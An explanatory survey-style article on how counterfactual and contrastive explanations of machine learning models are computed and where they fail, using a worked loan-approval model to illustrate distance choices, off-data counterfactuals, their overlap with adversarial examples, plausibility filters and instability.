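# How contrastive and counterfactual explanations of machine learning models fail, and what should be disclosed about them

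## What contrastive explanations claim and how they are computed

A contrastive explanation of a machine learning model states why the model gave one output and not another, usually by naming a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank that uses a model to assess loans might tell a rejected applicant that she would have been approved with $10,000 more in her account. The changed version of the input (same applicant, larger balance) is called a counterfactual.

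Such explanations became popular after Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using them to explain automated decisions to the people affected without describing the model's inner workings. They were thinking of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people contest certain automated decisions. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call counterfactuals the standard approach in the machine learning literature for helping people understand decisions made about them.

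In the loan case, the bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model to decide. It may have bought the model and the explanation method from a provider. The refused applicant, who receives the explanation, is the explainee. She sees only one sentence about one changed input and isn't told how the model behaves otherwise, so a formally correct counterfactual can still mislead her, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*.

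### Fact, foil and counterfactual

The word "contrastive" comes from the philosophy of explanation. Peter Lipton called the event that happened the fact, and the event that might have happened in its place the foil. To explain why the fact happened rather than the foil, he argued, one has to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the foil's case. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, illustrates this with a program that labels a picture "crow". The beak, feathers and wings all count towards the label, but magpies have them too, so they don't explain why the program did not answer "magpie". That explanation has to cite the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan.

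People often leave the foil unsaid. Miller's earlier survey of the social science literature, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened a door. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, which being hot would explain equally well. The foil can be unclear even when a loan model's only outputs are approval and refusal. The applicant may be wondering why she did not get a smaller loan, or why the bank approved her colleague. The question about the colleague compares two real cases, and Miller calls the second a surrogate to distinguish it from an imagined foil.

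The foil is an output (approval), and the counterfactual is an input that would have produced it (the applicant with the larger balance).

Some contrastive explanations name something absent from the input. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, took the idea from medicine. A patient with cough, cold and fever but no sputum or chills most likely has flu rather than pneumonia. Sputum and chills are pertinent negatives, features that must stay absent for the diagnosis to hold. Pertinent positives are features whose presence alone is enough for the output. For a handwritten 3, their method found that adding a small horizontal line at the top would change the network's output to 5, so the absence of that line is part of why the image is classified as a 3. There is little new in this mathematically, since the program searches for a small change that alters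 the output, but may only add to the input. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) treats finding a pertinent negative as equivalent to finding a counterfactual, so the two share most of their possible failures.

### The smallest change, and who decides what is small

Write x for the original input, x′ for a changed version, f for the model and d for a distance between inputs. The standard problem is then:

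minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

When the model has more than two possible outputs, the condition becomes f(x′) = y′, where y′ is the foil. Many methods add constraints, such as requiring x′ to resemble real cases or to keep a person's age unchanged.

A loan model small enough to check by hand shows what the distance does. Günther and colleagues describe an applicant with a yearly income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000, whom a bank advises to reach a balance of $14,000. Suppose the bank's model approves a loan whenever

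0.5 × income + balance ≥ 39

with both amounts in thousands of dollars. The applicant scores 25 + 4 = 29, ten points short. A balance of 14 closes the gap. So does an income of 70, and so does any suitable mixture, such as an income of 60 with a balance of 9.

Which of these is closest depends on how distance is measured. In raw dollars, the change in balance is smaller, 10 against 20, but a thousand dollars of yearly income is not equivalent to a thousand dollars of savings. Methods therefore usually divide each change by a feature scale, a number for how much that feature typically varies, and add up the results. The table shows two choices of scale.

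| Scale for income and balance | Raise balance to 14 | Raise income to 70 | Closest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 and 5 | 10 / 5 = 2 | 20 / 20 = 1 | income 70 |
| 10 and 10 | 10 / 10 = 1 | 20 / 10 = 2 | balance 14 |

Both rows use the same model and the same applicant. A deployer could choose either pair of scales in good faith, for example by measuring the spread of incomes and balances among all adults or only among its own customers. The type of distance also matters. With plain Euclidean distance in thousands of dollars, the closest point is a mixture of the two rows' results, with an income of 54 and a balance of 12.

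Wachter and colleagues found the same effect on real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score and race, then looked for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With unscaled squared distance, the closest counterfactual had an impossible grade-point average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Dividing by each feature's standard deviation changed these to 3.5 and 33.1. Their preferred distance sums the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (the median gap between the feature's values and their median). This distance left the grade-point average at 3.7 and changed only the exam score, to 32.4.

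They offered that distance as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each subject and task. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) likewise say that how heavily to penalize a change depends on the use and may take domain knowledge to set, but they find that many toolboxes default to a generic distance. Because the distance affects which explanation an applicant receives, an engineer who keeps the default is also making a choice about that explanation.

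### How programs search

Gradient search works on models whose score changes smoothly with the input. Wachter and colleagues replace the strict condition with a penalty and minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is now the model's score, y′ the desired score and λ the weight on missing it. From a random starting point, the program repeatedly moves x′ in the direction that lowers this sum. If λ is small, the cheapest compromise stops short of the target. In the loan example, with scales of 20 and 5 and λ = 0.05, the minimum lies at an income of 68, one point below approval. With λ = 5 it lies at 69.98, which is still a hair below. So the program raises λ and solves again until the answer is near enough, and a careful engineer then runs the final, rounded figures through the model. The program also starts from several random points, because a search of this kind can get stuck at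 a spot that beats its neighbours without being the best overall.

*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) presents Growing Spheres, a method that needs no gradients or data, only the ability to query the model. It samples random points in a small ball around x and shrinks the ball until every point in it gets the same output as x. Then it samples in successive layers further out until some point gets a different output, and keeps the nearest such point. That point normally differs from x in every feature, so the method simplifies it by resetting features to their original values, smallest change first, as long as the new output stays the same. On the loan model, with both features in thousands of dollars, it would find a point near an income of 54 and a balance of 12. It would then try resetting the income, find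 that this leads to a refusal again, and stop, keeping both changes.

Diverse-set methods look for several counterfactuals at once. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) presents one such program, DiCE. It minimises a penalty for missing the desired output, plus the counterfactuals' average distance from x, minus a measure of how far they differ from one another. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, that measure equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is zero when they coincide and approaches one as they separate. Such a search could give the loan applicant both the balance of 14 and the income of 70. The user can also cap or freeze a feature. DiCE drops the squared penalty, because pulling the score all the way to certain approval makes the changes larger than they need to be. It uses a penalty that falls to zero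 once the score clears the threshold by a set margin.

Other search methods include genetic algorithms and integer programming. Some methods guarantee how close the result is to the original input, but Artelt and colleagues describe most as heuristics that return a valid answer without guaranteeing that it is the best one. They also review the theory and report that solving the problem exactly is computationally hard for most kinds of model, with exceptions that include decision trees and monotonic classifiers. The "smallest change" in an explanation is normally the smallest one the program found.

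### Measures of quality

Researchers compare the results on a handful of measures:

- **Validity** is the property that the model really gives the other output at x′. Benchmarks report the share of counterfactuals that have it.
- **Proximity** is how small the total change is, and **sparsity** how few features it touches. The balance of 14 changes one feature of two.
- **Plausibility** is how closely x′ resembles real cases. The usual picture is of a data manifold, the region of input space where real cases occur, and an off-manifold counterfactual lies outside it.

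Plausibility is the hardest of these to define, and different papers use the term for different measurements. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to the data and computes how probable x′ is under that model. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) uses the average distance to the nearest training examples and an "oracle score", which checks whether two separately trained classifiers agree on the new output. *CONFEX* (2025) uses an outlier detector that returns +1 or −1. It also measures how much the counterfactual changes when x changes slightly, and how well it holds when x′ itself shifts.

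It can be unclear from a metric's name whether a higher score is better. Sparsity scores commonly count the changed features, so a sparser explanation has a lower score. Mothilal and colleagues define proximity as the negative of the distance, so higher is better, while others report the distance itself.

Improving a counterfactual on one measure can make it worse on another. Furman and colleagues ran 14 methods on 18 datasets under one protocol, and no method was best on every measure. Two methods that model the data distribution reached near-perfect validity with strong plausibility. Wachter's method and CADEX found counterfactuals closer to the original input, but these could fall where data are sparse. DiCE was among the methods that changed the fewest features. Knowing that a method "performs well" is therefore of little use without knowing which measure was used.

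A counterfactual explanation is usually faithful at the counterfactual input x′, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model does there. It gives the real model's output, which anyone with access to the model can confirm with one query. Some other explanation methods instead describe a simpler model built to approximate the real one.

### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant: "With a balance of $14,000 you would have received the loan." What has it claimed?

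At the least, a counterfactual explanation makes a claim about the model at one point. In the loan example, the claim is that this version of the model would have approved the application if the balance had been 14 and everything else the same. That is true, since 25 + 14 = 39. Wachter and colleagues define counterfactual explanations this way, with all other variables held constant, and stress that they require no knowledge of causes in the world. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, warn that counterfactuals look like causal insights but only describe the boundary between the model's outputs, unless a causal model produced them.

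The applicant will probably take the explanation to mean that if she saves $10,000 and applies again, she will get the loan. That is true only if she can save the money, the bank is still using the same model, and her other features do not change in a way that prevents approval. Researchers use the term "recourse" for a set of actions that would reverse an unfavourable decision. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) write that counterfactuals tell people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". They prove that changing only the features named in the explanation is guaranteed to work in general only if those features do not affect the model's other inputs. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) therefore distinguishes contrastive explanations from "consequential recommendations", which account for these effects.

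She may also take the letter as evidence that the decision maker was honest, that her balance was the real reason, and that the bank treated her properly. The counterfactual gives very little support for these conclusions. Suppose her income is really $70,000 and someone entered it as $50,000. The sentence about her balance is still true of the model but gives her no hint of the mistake, whereas "with an income of $70,000 you would have received the loan" would have exposed it at once. Under the two pairs of scales above, the choice of scale determines which sentence she gets. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people contest decisions, but Huang and Grote find them an inefficient tool for detecting errors in data or computation. They also distinguish contesting one decision from justifying the use of the model at all, which developers and decision makers have to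 do based on its record across everyone it is used on.

Counterfactuals are similarly one-sided as evidence of discrimination. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, as Wachter and colleagues point out. A provider whose interests conflict with the applicant's can also choose among many correct explanations. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that this freedom lets a provider produce explanations that nobody can effectively contest, even without deliberately manipulating a particular method.

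Whether an explanation has failed depends on the claim it was meant to support. Laugel and colleagues state that their method explains the classifier, not the reality behind it, so they accept absurd counterfactuals. A counterfactual with a grade-point average of −1.6 can be useful to an engineer probing where a model changes its answer, but a student who asked how to improve her prospects could not act on it.

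## Counterfactuals that lie outside the data

Training ties a model's output to the correct answer only where there are training cases. Elsewhere, the output is a by-product of the kind of model the engineers chose. A loan model will give an answer for someone with a $9,000 income and $2 million in savings, even if the bank has never had such a customer. This rarely matters in ordinary use, since most applicants resemble earlier ones. It matters more for counterfactuals because the search queries the model in regions with no past applicants and keeps the nearest point that changes the output.

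Suppose the bank replaces its simple rule with a more flexible model that overfits, meaning it reproduces accidents of its training data along with the real pattern. The new model still approves a loan whenever 0.5 × income + balance reaches 39. It also approves a small pocket of applications with an income from 49.8 to 50.2 and a balance from 4.5 to 5, all in thousands of dollars. No training case lies in that pocket. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, can create such a pocket where the splits of several trees happen to cross.

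The applicant has an income of 50 and a balance of 4, so the bank now tells her that she would have received the loan with $500 more in her account. That is true of the model, and the change is small and affects only one feature. But her score under the main rule would still be 29.5, and the bank's records contain no evidence that people with $4,500 repay more often than people with $4,000. If she saved $1,500 instead, the model would reject her again.

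Changing the distance measure does not help much. With feature scales of 20 and 5 for income and balance, the pocket is 0.1 away and the nearest ordinary counterfactual is 1 away. With scales of 10 and 10, the figures are 0.05 and 1. An income of 70 would be closer than the pocket only if the scale for income were more than 40 times the scale for balance. A better search doesn't help either. A solver guaranteed to find the smallest change will always return the pocket, whereas a gradient search may miss it because the model's score does not indicate where the pocket is until the search is inside it.

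### The same search as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although its meaning has not changed. One well-known case is a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labels a rifle. Freiesleben (2020) points out in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that attackers can find such inputs by solving the same minimisation problem that Wachter and colleagues proposed for finding counterfactuals.

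Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the results coincide. They assume that the model is roughly linear near the input, so that its score is f(x) = w·x + b, with approval at zero or above. DeepFool, a standard attack, then changes the input by

−f(x) / ‖w‖² × w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For the original loan model, w is (0.5, 1), ‖w‖² is 1.25 and f(x) is 29 − 39 = −10. The attack therefore adds 8 × (0.5, 1), or 4 to the income and 8 to the balance, and arrives at an income of 54 and a balance of 12. That is exactly the closest counterfactual under plain Euclidean distance. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the Wachter search, DeepFool and a third method, the Carlini-Wagner attack, all give the same answer for suitable settings, and that their answers stay closer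 together when the input is already near the boundary.

In a two-column table, a counterfactual outside the data still looks like advice, but in an image it can look almost the same as the original, because small changes to many pixels add up. In a linear model of a 28 × 28 pixel image, with a weight of plus or minus 0.1 on each pixel, changing one pixel by 2% of the brightness range moves the score by 0.002. Changing all 784 pixels by 2%, each in the direction its weight favours, moves the score by 1.57, and a person would hardly notice. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, works this way. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that a search for image counterfactuals can collapse into such an attack, because the altered image is both valid and close to the original.

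Researchers disagree about what separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, treat them as formally equivalent but different in meaning, because a counterfactual explains something only if people can interpret what changed. For Freiesleben, an adversarial example must be misclassified and need not be the closest possible input. In his example, a loan applicant learns that she would have been approved with a higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan, which is a counterfactual explanation. If she instead gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has, that is an attack. Other researchers distinguish the two by the size of the change. *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reviews these distinctions, along with proposals to tie advice to the true outcome, one of which requires causal knowledge.

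By Freiesleben's criterion, the $500 counterfactual is adversarial if, with a balance of $4,500, the applicant would default on the loan. The bank needs data on who repaid to determine this, because querying the model only reveals its predictions.

Whether staying close to such data solves the problem depends on why adversarial examples exist, and Freiesleben describes several competing accounts. Szegedy and colleagues placed them in regions of low probability that training and test sets miss. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the near-linearity of many models, as in the pixel example. Tanay and Griffin argued that they lie slightly outside the data, near a tilted decision boundary. Ilyas and colleagues found that models also use patterns that predict the answer but that people don't use and that tiny changes can disrupt. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some adversarial changes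 don't come from missing data, and keeping the search near real cases will not remove them.

### Justified counterfactuals

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, proposed a criterion that excludes counterfactuals in the pocket. A training case justifies a counterfactual if the model classifies the training case correctly, gives both points the same output, and keeps giving that output along some continuous path between them. Suppose the bank's records include a customer with an income of 56 and a balance of 12.5 who repaid her loan. She justifies the counterfactual at 54 and 12, because a path connects the two points without leaving the approved region. She does not justify a counterfactual in the pocket, because every path from there to her passes through applications that the model refuses.

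A program cannot check every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues use a chain of points with the same output, each within a small distance ε of the next. Their test, Local Risk Assessment, measures how common unjustified counterfactuals are around a given input:

1. Find the nearest correctly classified training case with a different output, and draw a ball around the input that just reaches it.
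2. Sample many random points in the ball and keep those that get the other output.
3. Group the points that form chains, and mark as justified the group that contains the training case.
4. Sample in wider and wider shells, in case the other groups connect to training cases further out. Groups that stop growing without reaching one are unjustified.

In tests on four datasets, mostly with random forests of 200 trees, between 29% and 81% of the test cases had at least one unjustified region nearby. The highest figure came from data on criminal recidivism, where on average 27% of the sampled points with the other output were unjustified. On Boston housing data, 63% of cases had such a region with a random forest and 29% with a support vector machine, which draws smoother boundaries. By design, logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals.

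A region of unjustified points near the input is only a problem if the search ends up there. Laugel and colleagues therefore ran three counterfactual methods, including Growing Spheres, on the inputs where at least a quarter of the flipped points nearby were unjustified. The worst result was on the small iris flower dataset, where only 63% of the counterfactuals were justified. On the housing and recidivism data, at least 84% were. Pockets of unjustified points were common in these experiments, but the methods usually returned justified counterfactuals even for these inputs.

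These results are from 2019 and concern small tables, which the test was designed for. The test can also miss a pocket. The pocket in the loan example has an area of 0.2, while the ball around the applicant has a radius of about 10.4 and an area of about 340, so a run with 1,000 samples would miss the pocket slightly more often than not. Growing Spheres, which works outwards from a very small ball, would probably find it. With hundreds of features instead of two, random sampling covers far less of the space.

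### Penalties for leaving the data

A test of this kind diagnoses a problem but does not produce a better explanation. The most direct remedy is to penalise implausible points during the search. If an engineer can estimate p(x′ | y′), the density of real cases with the desired outcome at the point x′, the Wachter formula becomes

minimise λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) − β × log p(x′ | y′)

where β sets how much the search will pay in distance to reach a more typical case. Few training cases lie near the $500 pocket that also have the desired outcome, so the last term makes it expensive.

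Distances to neighbours can replace the density estimate. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019), a workshop paper, uses the ratio

P(x′) = d(x′, a) / d(a, b)

Here a is the training case nearest to x′ among those that the model correctly gives the same output as x′, and b is the nearest other such case to a. This is the local outlier factor, a standard score for detecting outliers, computed with a single neighbour. A value near 1 means that x′ is about as far from the data as the data are from each other. In the loan example, suppose a is the customer with an income of 56 and a balance of 12.5, and b is 2 units from a. The pocket at 50 and 4.5 is 10 units from a, so it scores 5. The counterfactual at 54 and 12 is about 2 units from a, so it scores about 1.

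On a two-dimensional version of the iris data, Growing Spheres produced a counterfactual with a score of 0.82, while a second method, HCLS, produced one with a score of 12.98 for the same flower. HCLS looks for the point within a set budget where the model is most confident, and models can be extremely confident far from any data. A search can therefore leave the data by going too far as well as by stopping too early. Of the HCLS results, 87% scored below 3 and most of the others scored around 14, a split that an average would have hidden.

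Some methods use the score as a strict filter. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) minimises terms for distance, sparsity and the gap to the decision boundary, and adds an infinite penalty to any candidate that the local outlier factor marks as an outlier. The outlier threshold therefore determines which explanations the method can return.

Neighbour scores also have weaknesses. If a has an exact duplicate in the training data, d(a, b) is zero and the ratio is meaningless, so implementations normally use more than one neighbour. A low score also does not guarantee a connection, because a pocket can lie close to approved customers and still be separated from them by a strip of refusals. For this reason, Laugel and colleagues treat closeness and connectedness as separate requirements. Applicants who differ from most past customers may fare worst under either penalty, since the nearest plausible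 region can be far from them.

### Generative explainers

Neighbour distances work poorly for images, because two photographs of the same face can differ in almost every pixel. Many methods for images instead rely on a generative model, a second network trained to produce realistic inputs. REVISE, developed by Joshi and colleagues, uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input into a short code z and rebuilds it with a decoder g. The search changes the code, so x′ is always something the decoder can produce:

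minimise loss(f(g(z)), y′) + λ × d(x, g(z)) over all codes z

Newer methods use diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in many small steps, and steer those steps towards the desired output.

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) show how this remedy can go wrong in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They trained a simple network on handwritten digits to over 90% accuracy, then looked for changes that would make it classify an image of a 9 as a 7. Wachter's method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original. A method by Schut and colleagues, which looks for points where the model is confident, returned what looked like an adversarial example. REVISE returned something much more like a 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

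The REVISE image looks best, but it may not describe the network best. Much of its appearance comes from the autoencoder, which has learned what a 7 looks like, and the network may not have learned this. The network also classifies the nearly unchanged 9 as a 7, which someone who sees only the REVISE image would not find out.

Generative methods can also fail to find valid counterfactuals. Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu, in *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*, compared three such methods on the same digits. When the task was to turn a 1 into an 8, all of REVISE's results were valid, compared with 65% of C3LT's and 15% of CounteRGAN's. The classifier was 99.95% accurate on that task.

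A change that stays on the data manifold can still be adversarial. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method that searches an autoencoder's codes, with an attack that searches a generator's codes for "natural" adversarial examples. The two methods solve the same problem if they use the same generator and encoder and no feature is held fixed.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in diffusion-based methods in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. They trained a second network, from different starting weights, to imitate the classifier being explained, and checked whether each counterfactual also changed the copy's output. A change that works only on the original probably exploits a quirk of its weights. For a classifier of smiling faces, 91% of the successful counterfactuals from DiME also worked on the copy,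 as did 78% of those from its faster variant, FastDiME. The researchers then added a small copyright tag to the training photographs in a way that correlated with smiling. On a classifier trained on those photographs, the figures fell to 12% for DiME and 15% for FastDiME.

Their own method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, follows the gradients of a smoothed imitation of the classifier, so that small local bumps do not attract the search. It then tests the results on the real classifier. All of its successful counterfactuals for the tagged photographs passed. In a separate experiment with synthetic squares, removing the diffusion model from the method cut the pass rate from 96% to 41%. Without the smoothing, the method could hardly change the classifier's output.

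The check is limited because a quirk that disappears in the copy remains in the original, which is the model in use. In the loan example, a smoothed copy would probably lose the $500 pocket, but the bank would still approve anyone in it.

### Faithfulness before plausibility

Altmeyer and colleagues proposed a search method that does not use a second model to determine what is realistic. They consider faithfulness at a single point too weak a requirement, since all three versions of the 7 meet it. Under their stricter definition, a counterfactual is faithful if it looks like a draw from p_θ(x | y′), the distribution of inputs that the model associates with the desired outcome. It is plausible if it looks like a draw from p(x | y′), the distribution of real cases with that outcome.

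They estimate the second distribution using the model's energy, which is the negative of its raw score for the desired class. Starting from random noise, a program repeatedly moves the input towards lower energy and adds a little randomness. The resulting samples show what the model treats as typical. Unfaithfulness is a counterfactual's average distance to these samples, and implausibility is its average distance to real training cases of the desired class.

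Their method, ECCCo, minimises

loss(f(x′), y′) + λ₁ × d(x, x′) + λ₂ × energy(x′ | y′) + λ₃ × Ω(x′)

The last term comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to turn a model's output into a set of plausible labels. The set is large when the model's prediction is uncertain, and Ω penalises large sets. The method therefore favours points that are typical according to the model and that it classifies with little uncertainty.

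The following table compares an ensemble of ordinary neural networks with an ensemble of joint energy models on California housing data. Joint energy models are trained to generate typical inputs as well as classify them. Lower figures are better in both columns.

| Model explained | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary networks | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
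| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy models | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

REVISE's counterfactuals have almost the same implausibility for both kinds of model (0.58 and 0.59), so they look equally sensible whichever model they explain. The implausibility of ECCCo's counterfactuals is 1.94 for the ordinary networks and 0.69 for the joint energy models. An engineer comparing the ECCCo results would see that the ordinary networks associate the desired outcome with implausible inputs.

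The faithfulness scores warrant caution. ECCCo minimises energy, and the unfaithfulness measure uses samples chosen for low energy, so the measure favours ECCCo. The differences on the digits were tiny. With the simple network, ECCCo scored 0.243 and Wachter's method scored 0.247. The measure also needs gradients, which decision trees do not have.

An ordinary classifier's predicted probabilities don't determine its energy. Adding the same quantity to the raw scores of all classes changes the energy but leaves the probabilities unchanged, and that quantity can vary from input to input. Two models could therefore predict the same probabilities for every possible applicant and still have different "typical" approved applicants. Training gives the energy a meaning in joint energy models, but for other models it is less clear that the samples reflect something the model has learned about the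 data.

### Should an implausible counterfactual be hidden?

Laugel and colleagues consider a counterfactual defective as an explanation if it has no link to real cases. In their example, a diagnostic tool's explanation that is based on no existing medical case would be useless to a physician and possibly dangerous. Altmeyer takes nearly the opposite view in his doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* (2026): "Inducing plausibility at all costs is a misguided paradigm for explainable AI." He warns that focusing on plausibility can lead people to trust systems that don't deserve it. Bender and colleagues likewise prefer an ugly image that reveals what a classifier relies on, such as the background, to a beautiful one that doesn't.

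The loan example suggests that both are right about different readers. If the bank adds a plausibility filter, the applicant is told that an income of 54 and a balance of 12 would be approved, which is better advice than the $500. But the filter does not change the model, which still approves someone with an income of 50.1 and a balance of 4.7 and refuses someone with 50.3 and 4.7. The filter also removes the one piece of evidence that would have led the bank's engineers to this fault. They need the unfiltered search, and they learn most by running it alongside the filtered one. A large gap between the nearest counterfactual and the nearest plausible one is a sign of an artefact and is worth reporting with the explanation.

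Bender and colleagues have some evidence that counterfactuals that reveal a classifier's flaws help people repair it. They simulated a user who knew which features were irrelevant, looked at the counterfactuals and proposed corrections to the training data. For the smile classifier with the copyright tags, retraining on corrections based on their method removed 70% of the classifier's errors on photographs without the misleading correlation, compared with 3% for corrections based on DiME. A real engineer would not have the simulated user's perfect knowledge, so the benefit in practice is probably smaller.

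Filtering is most justified when the explanation is meant as advice. But if the applicant takes the explanation as evidence that the model is sensible, filtering makes the model look better than it is.

### Training the model to have better counterfactuals

The conflict would disappear if the model's nearest counterfactuals were plausible. One way to achieve this for images is to train on adversarial examples, but Oueslati and colleagues note that the resulting models are often much less accurate. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) build counterfactuals into the training.

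In each round, a program picks some training cases, assigns each a different target class and runs a gradient search for counterfactuals, by default with a version of ECCCo. Finished counterfactuals serve as examples of inputs the model wrongly scores as typical. Training lowers the energy of real cases in the target class and raises the energy of these counterfactuals until the two are hard to tell apart. The program also keeps unfinished counterfactuals in which no feature has changed much. It treats these as adversarial examples and trains the model to keep giving them their original label. Users can mark features such as age as unchangeable, which should make the model rely on them less.

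The researchers compared this with conventional training of the same kind of neural network on nine datasets: four synthetic, four real tables and the handwritten digits. The counterfactuals' average distance to real target cases fell by about 10% on three of the real tables, which cover housing and credit, and by 6% on the digits. It did not change significantly on the fourth table, census data on adult incomes. The largest reduction, 59%, was on a synthetic dataset of concentric circles. A second measure, which compares the whole distribution of counterfactuals with the real cases, fell by more on the real tables, between 25% and 63%, but did not change significantly on the digits.

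The models also held up much better against adversarial attacks, but searches found valid counterfactuals less often. The share that succeeded fell from 99% to 68% on the census data and from 100% to 72% on one of the credit datasets. Altmeyer and colleagues do not see this as a flaw, since the method deliberately removes implausible counterfactuals that require only small changes, and a longer search can find more. Still, a refused applicant would be less likely to get an explanation from the same search. With some features marked as unchangeable, the changes that counterfactuals required were 66% smaller on the other credit dataset but 18% larger on the first. Accuracy on ordinary data stayed about the same, except on the other credit dataset, where it dropped substantially. The researchers suspect that the conventional model's higher accuracy there depended on meaningless associations.

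A deployer that has bought a finished model can't use the method unless the provider retrains or fine-tunes the model. The method also requires a model with gradients, which excludes random forests and boosted decision trees. Altmeyer cites evidence that boosted trees may do better than neural networks on the kind of tabular data banks use, so a bank may have to choose between the more accurate model and the one whose counterfactuals it can improve this way.

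## Instability, and how little one counterfactual says about nearby cases

Two people apply to the bank with the overfitted model, each with a balance of $4,000. One earns $50,000 and the other $50,300. The bank measures distance with a feature scale of 10 for both income and balance, and does not let the search lower anyone's income. For the first applicant, the closest counterfactual lies in the stray pocket of approvals, so the bank advises her to add $500 to her balance. The second applicant already earns more than anyone in the pocket and has to satisfy the main rule. Since 0.5 × 50.3 + 13.85 = 39, the bank advises him to add $9,850. Both explanations are true of the model, but a $300 difference in income makes the second applicant's recommended deposit almost twenty times as large as the first's.

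The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) classes this as a lack of robustness to input changes: similar inputs with the same output should get similar counterfactuals. A strict version of the requirement is

d(x₁′, x₂′) ≤ k × d(x₁, x₂)

for some fixed number k and all similar inputs x₁ and x₂. For the two applicants, the counterfactuals are about 31 times as far apart as the inputs. For incomes of $50,200 and $50,210, on either side of the pocket's edge, the ratio is about 940, and it grows without limit as the incomes approach each other. No value of k is large enough. Researchers also measure "local instability", the average distance between the counterfactual for one input and the counterfactuals for similar inputs.

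### How similar inputs reach different answers

The jump in the loan example comes from the model, so a perfect search would produce it too. Gradient searches add other jumps. Suppose another lender's model scores loans by their term. The score is lowest at 40 months and rises on both sides, and the lender approves terms of up to 24 months or at least 48. A gradient search moves the term in whichever direction raises the score. For an applicant who asked for 41 months, the search moves to 48, a change of 7 months. For one who asked for 39, it moves to 24, a change of 15 months, although 48 was only 9 months away. The search stops at 24 because every small step from there makes the result worse, which makes 24 a local minimum of the quantity being minimised.

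Many programs start from random points to avoid this trap, which makes the answer depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random draws. If the search for the 39-month applicant starts at a random term between 12 and 60 months, 58% of runs start below 40 months and end at 24. If the program tries five random starts and keeps the best result, about 7% of runs end at 24. The same person can therefore get different advice depending on the seed and on how many starts the engineer allowed. The feature scales, the weight λ and the size of each step can also change the answer.

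A more thorough search gives more repeatable answers, but not necessarily more sensible ones. As in the earlier sampling example, a search that draws 1,000 random points around the first applicant misses the pocket in slightly more than half of runs, so two runs with different seeds disagree about half the time. With 10,000 points, over 99% of runs find the pocket, so almost all of them return the misleading answer. Fixing the seed would also make the answer repeatable for her, but the applicant who earns $300 more would still get different advice.

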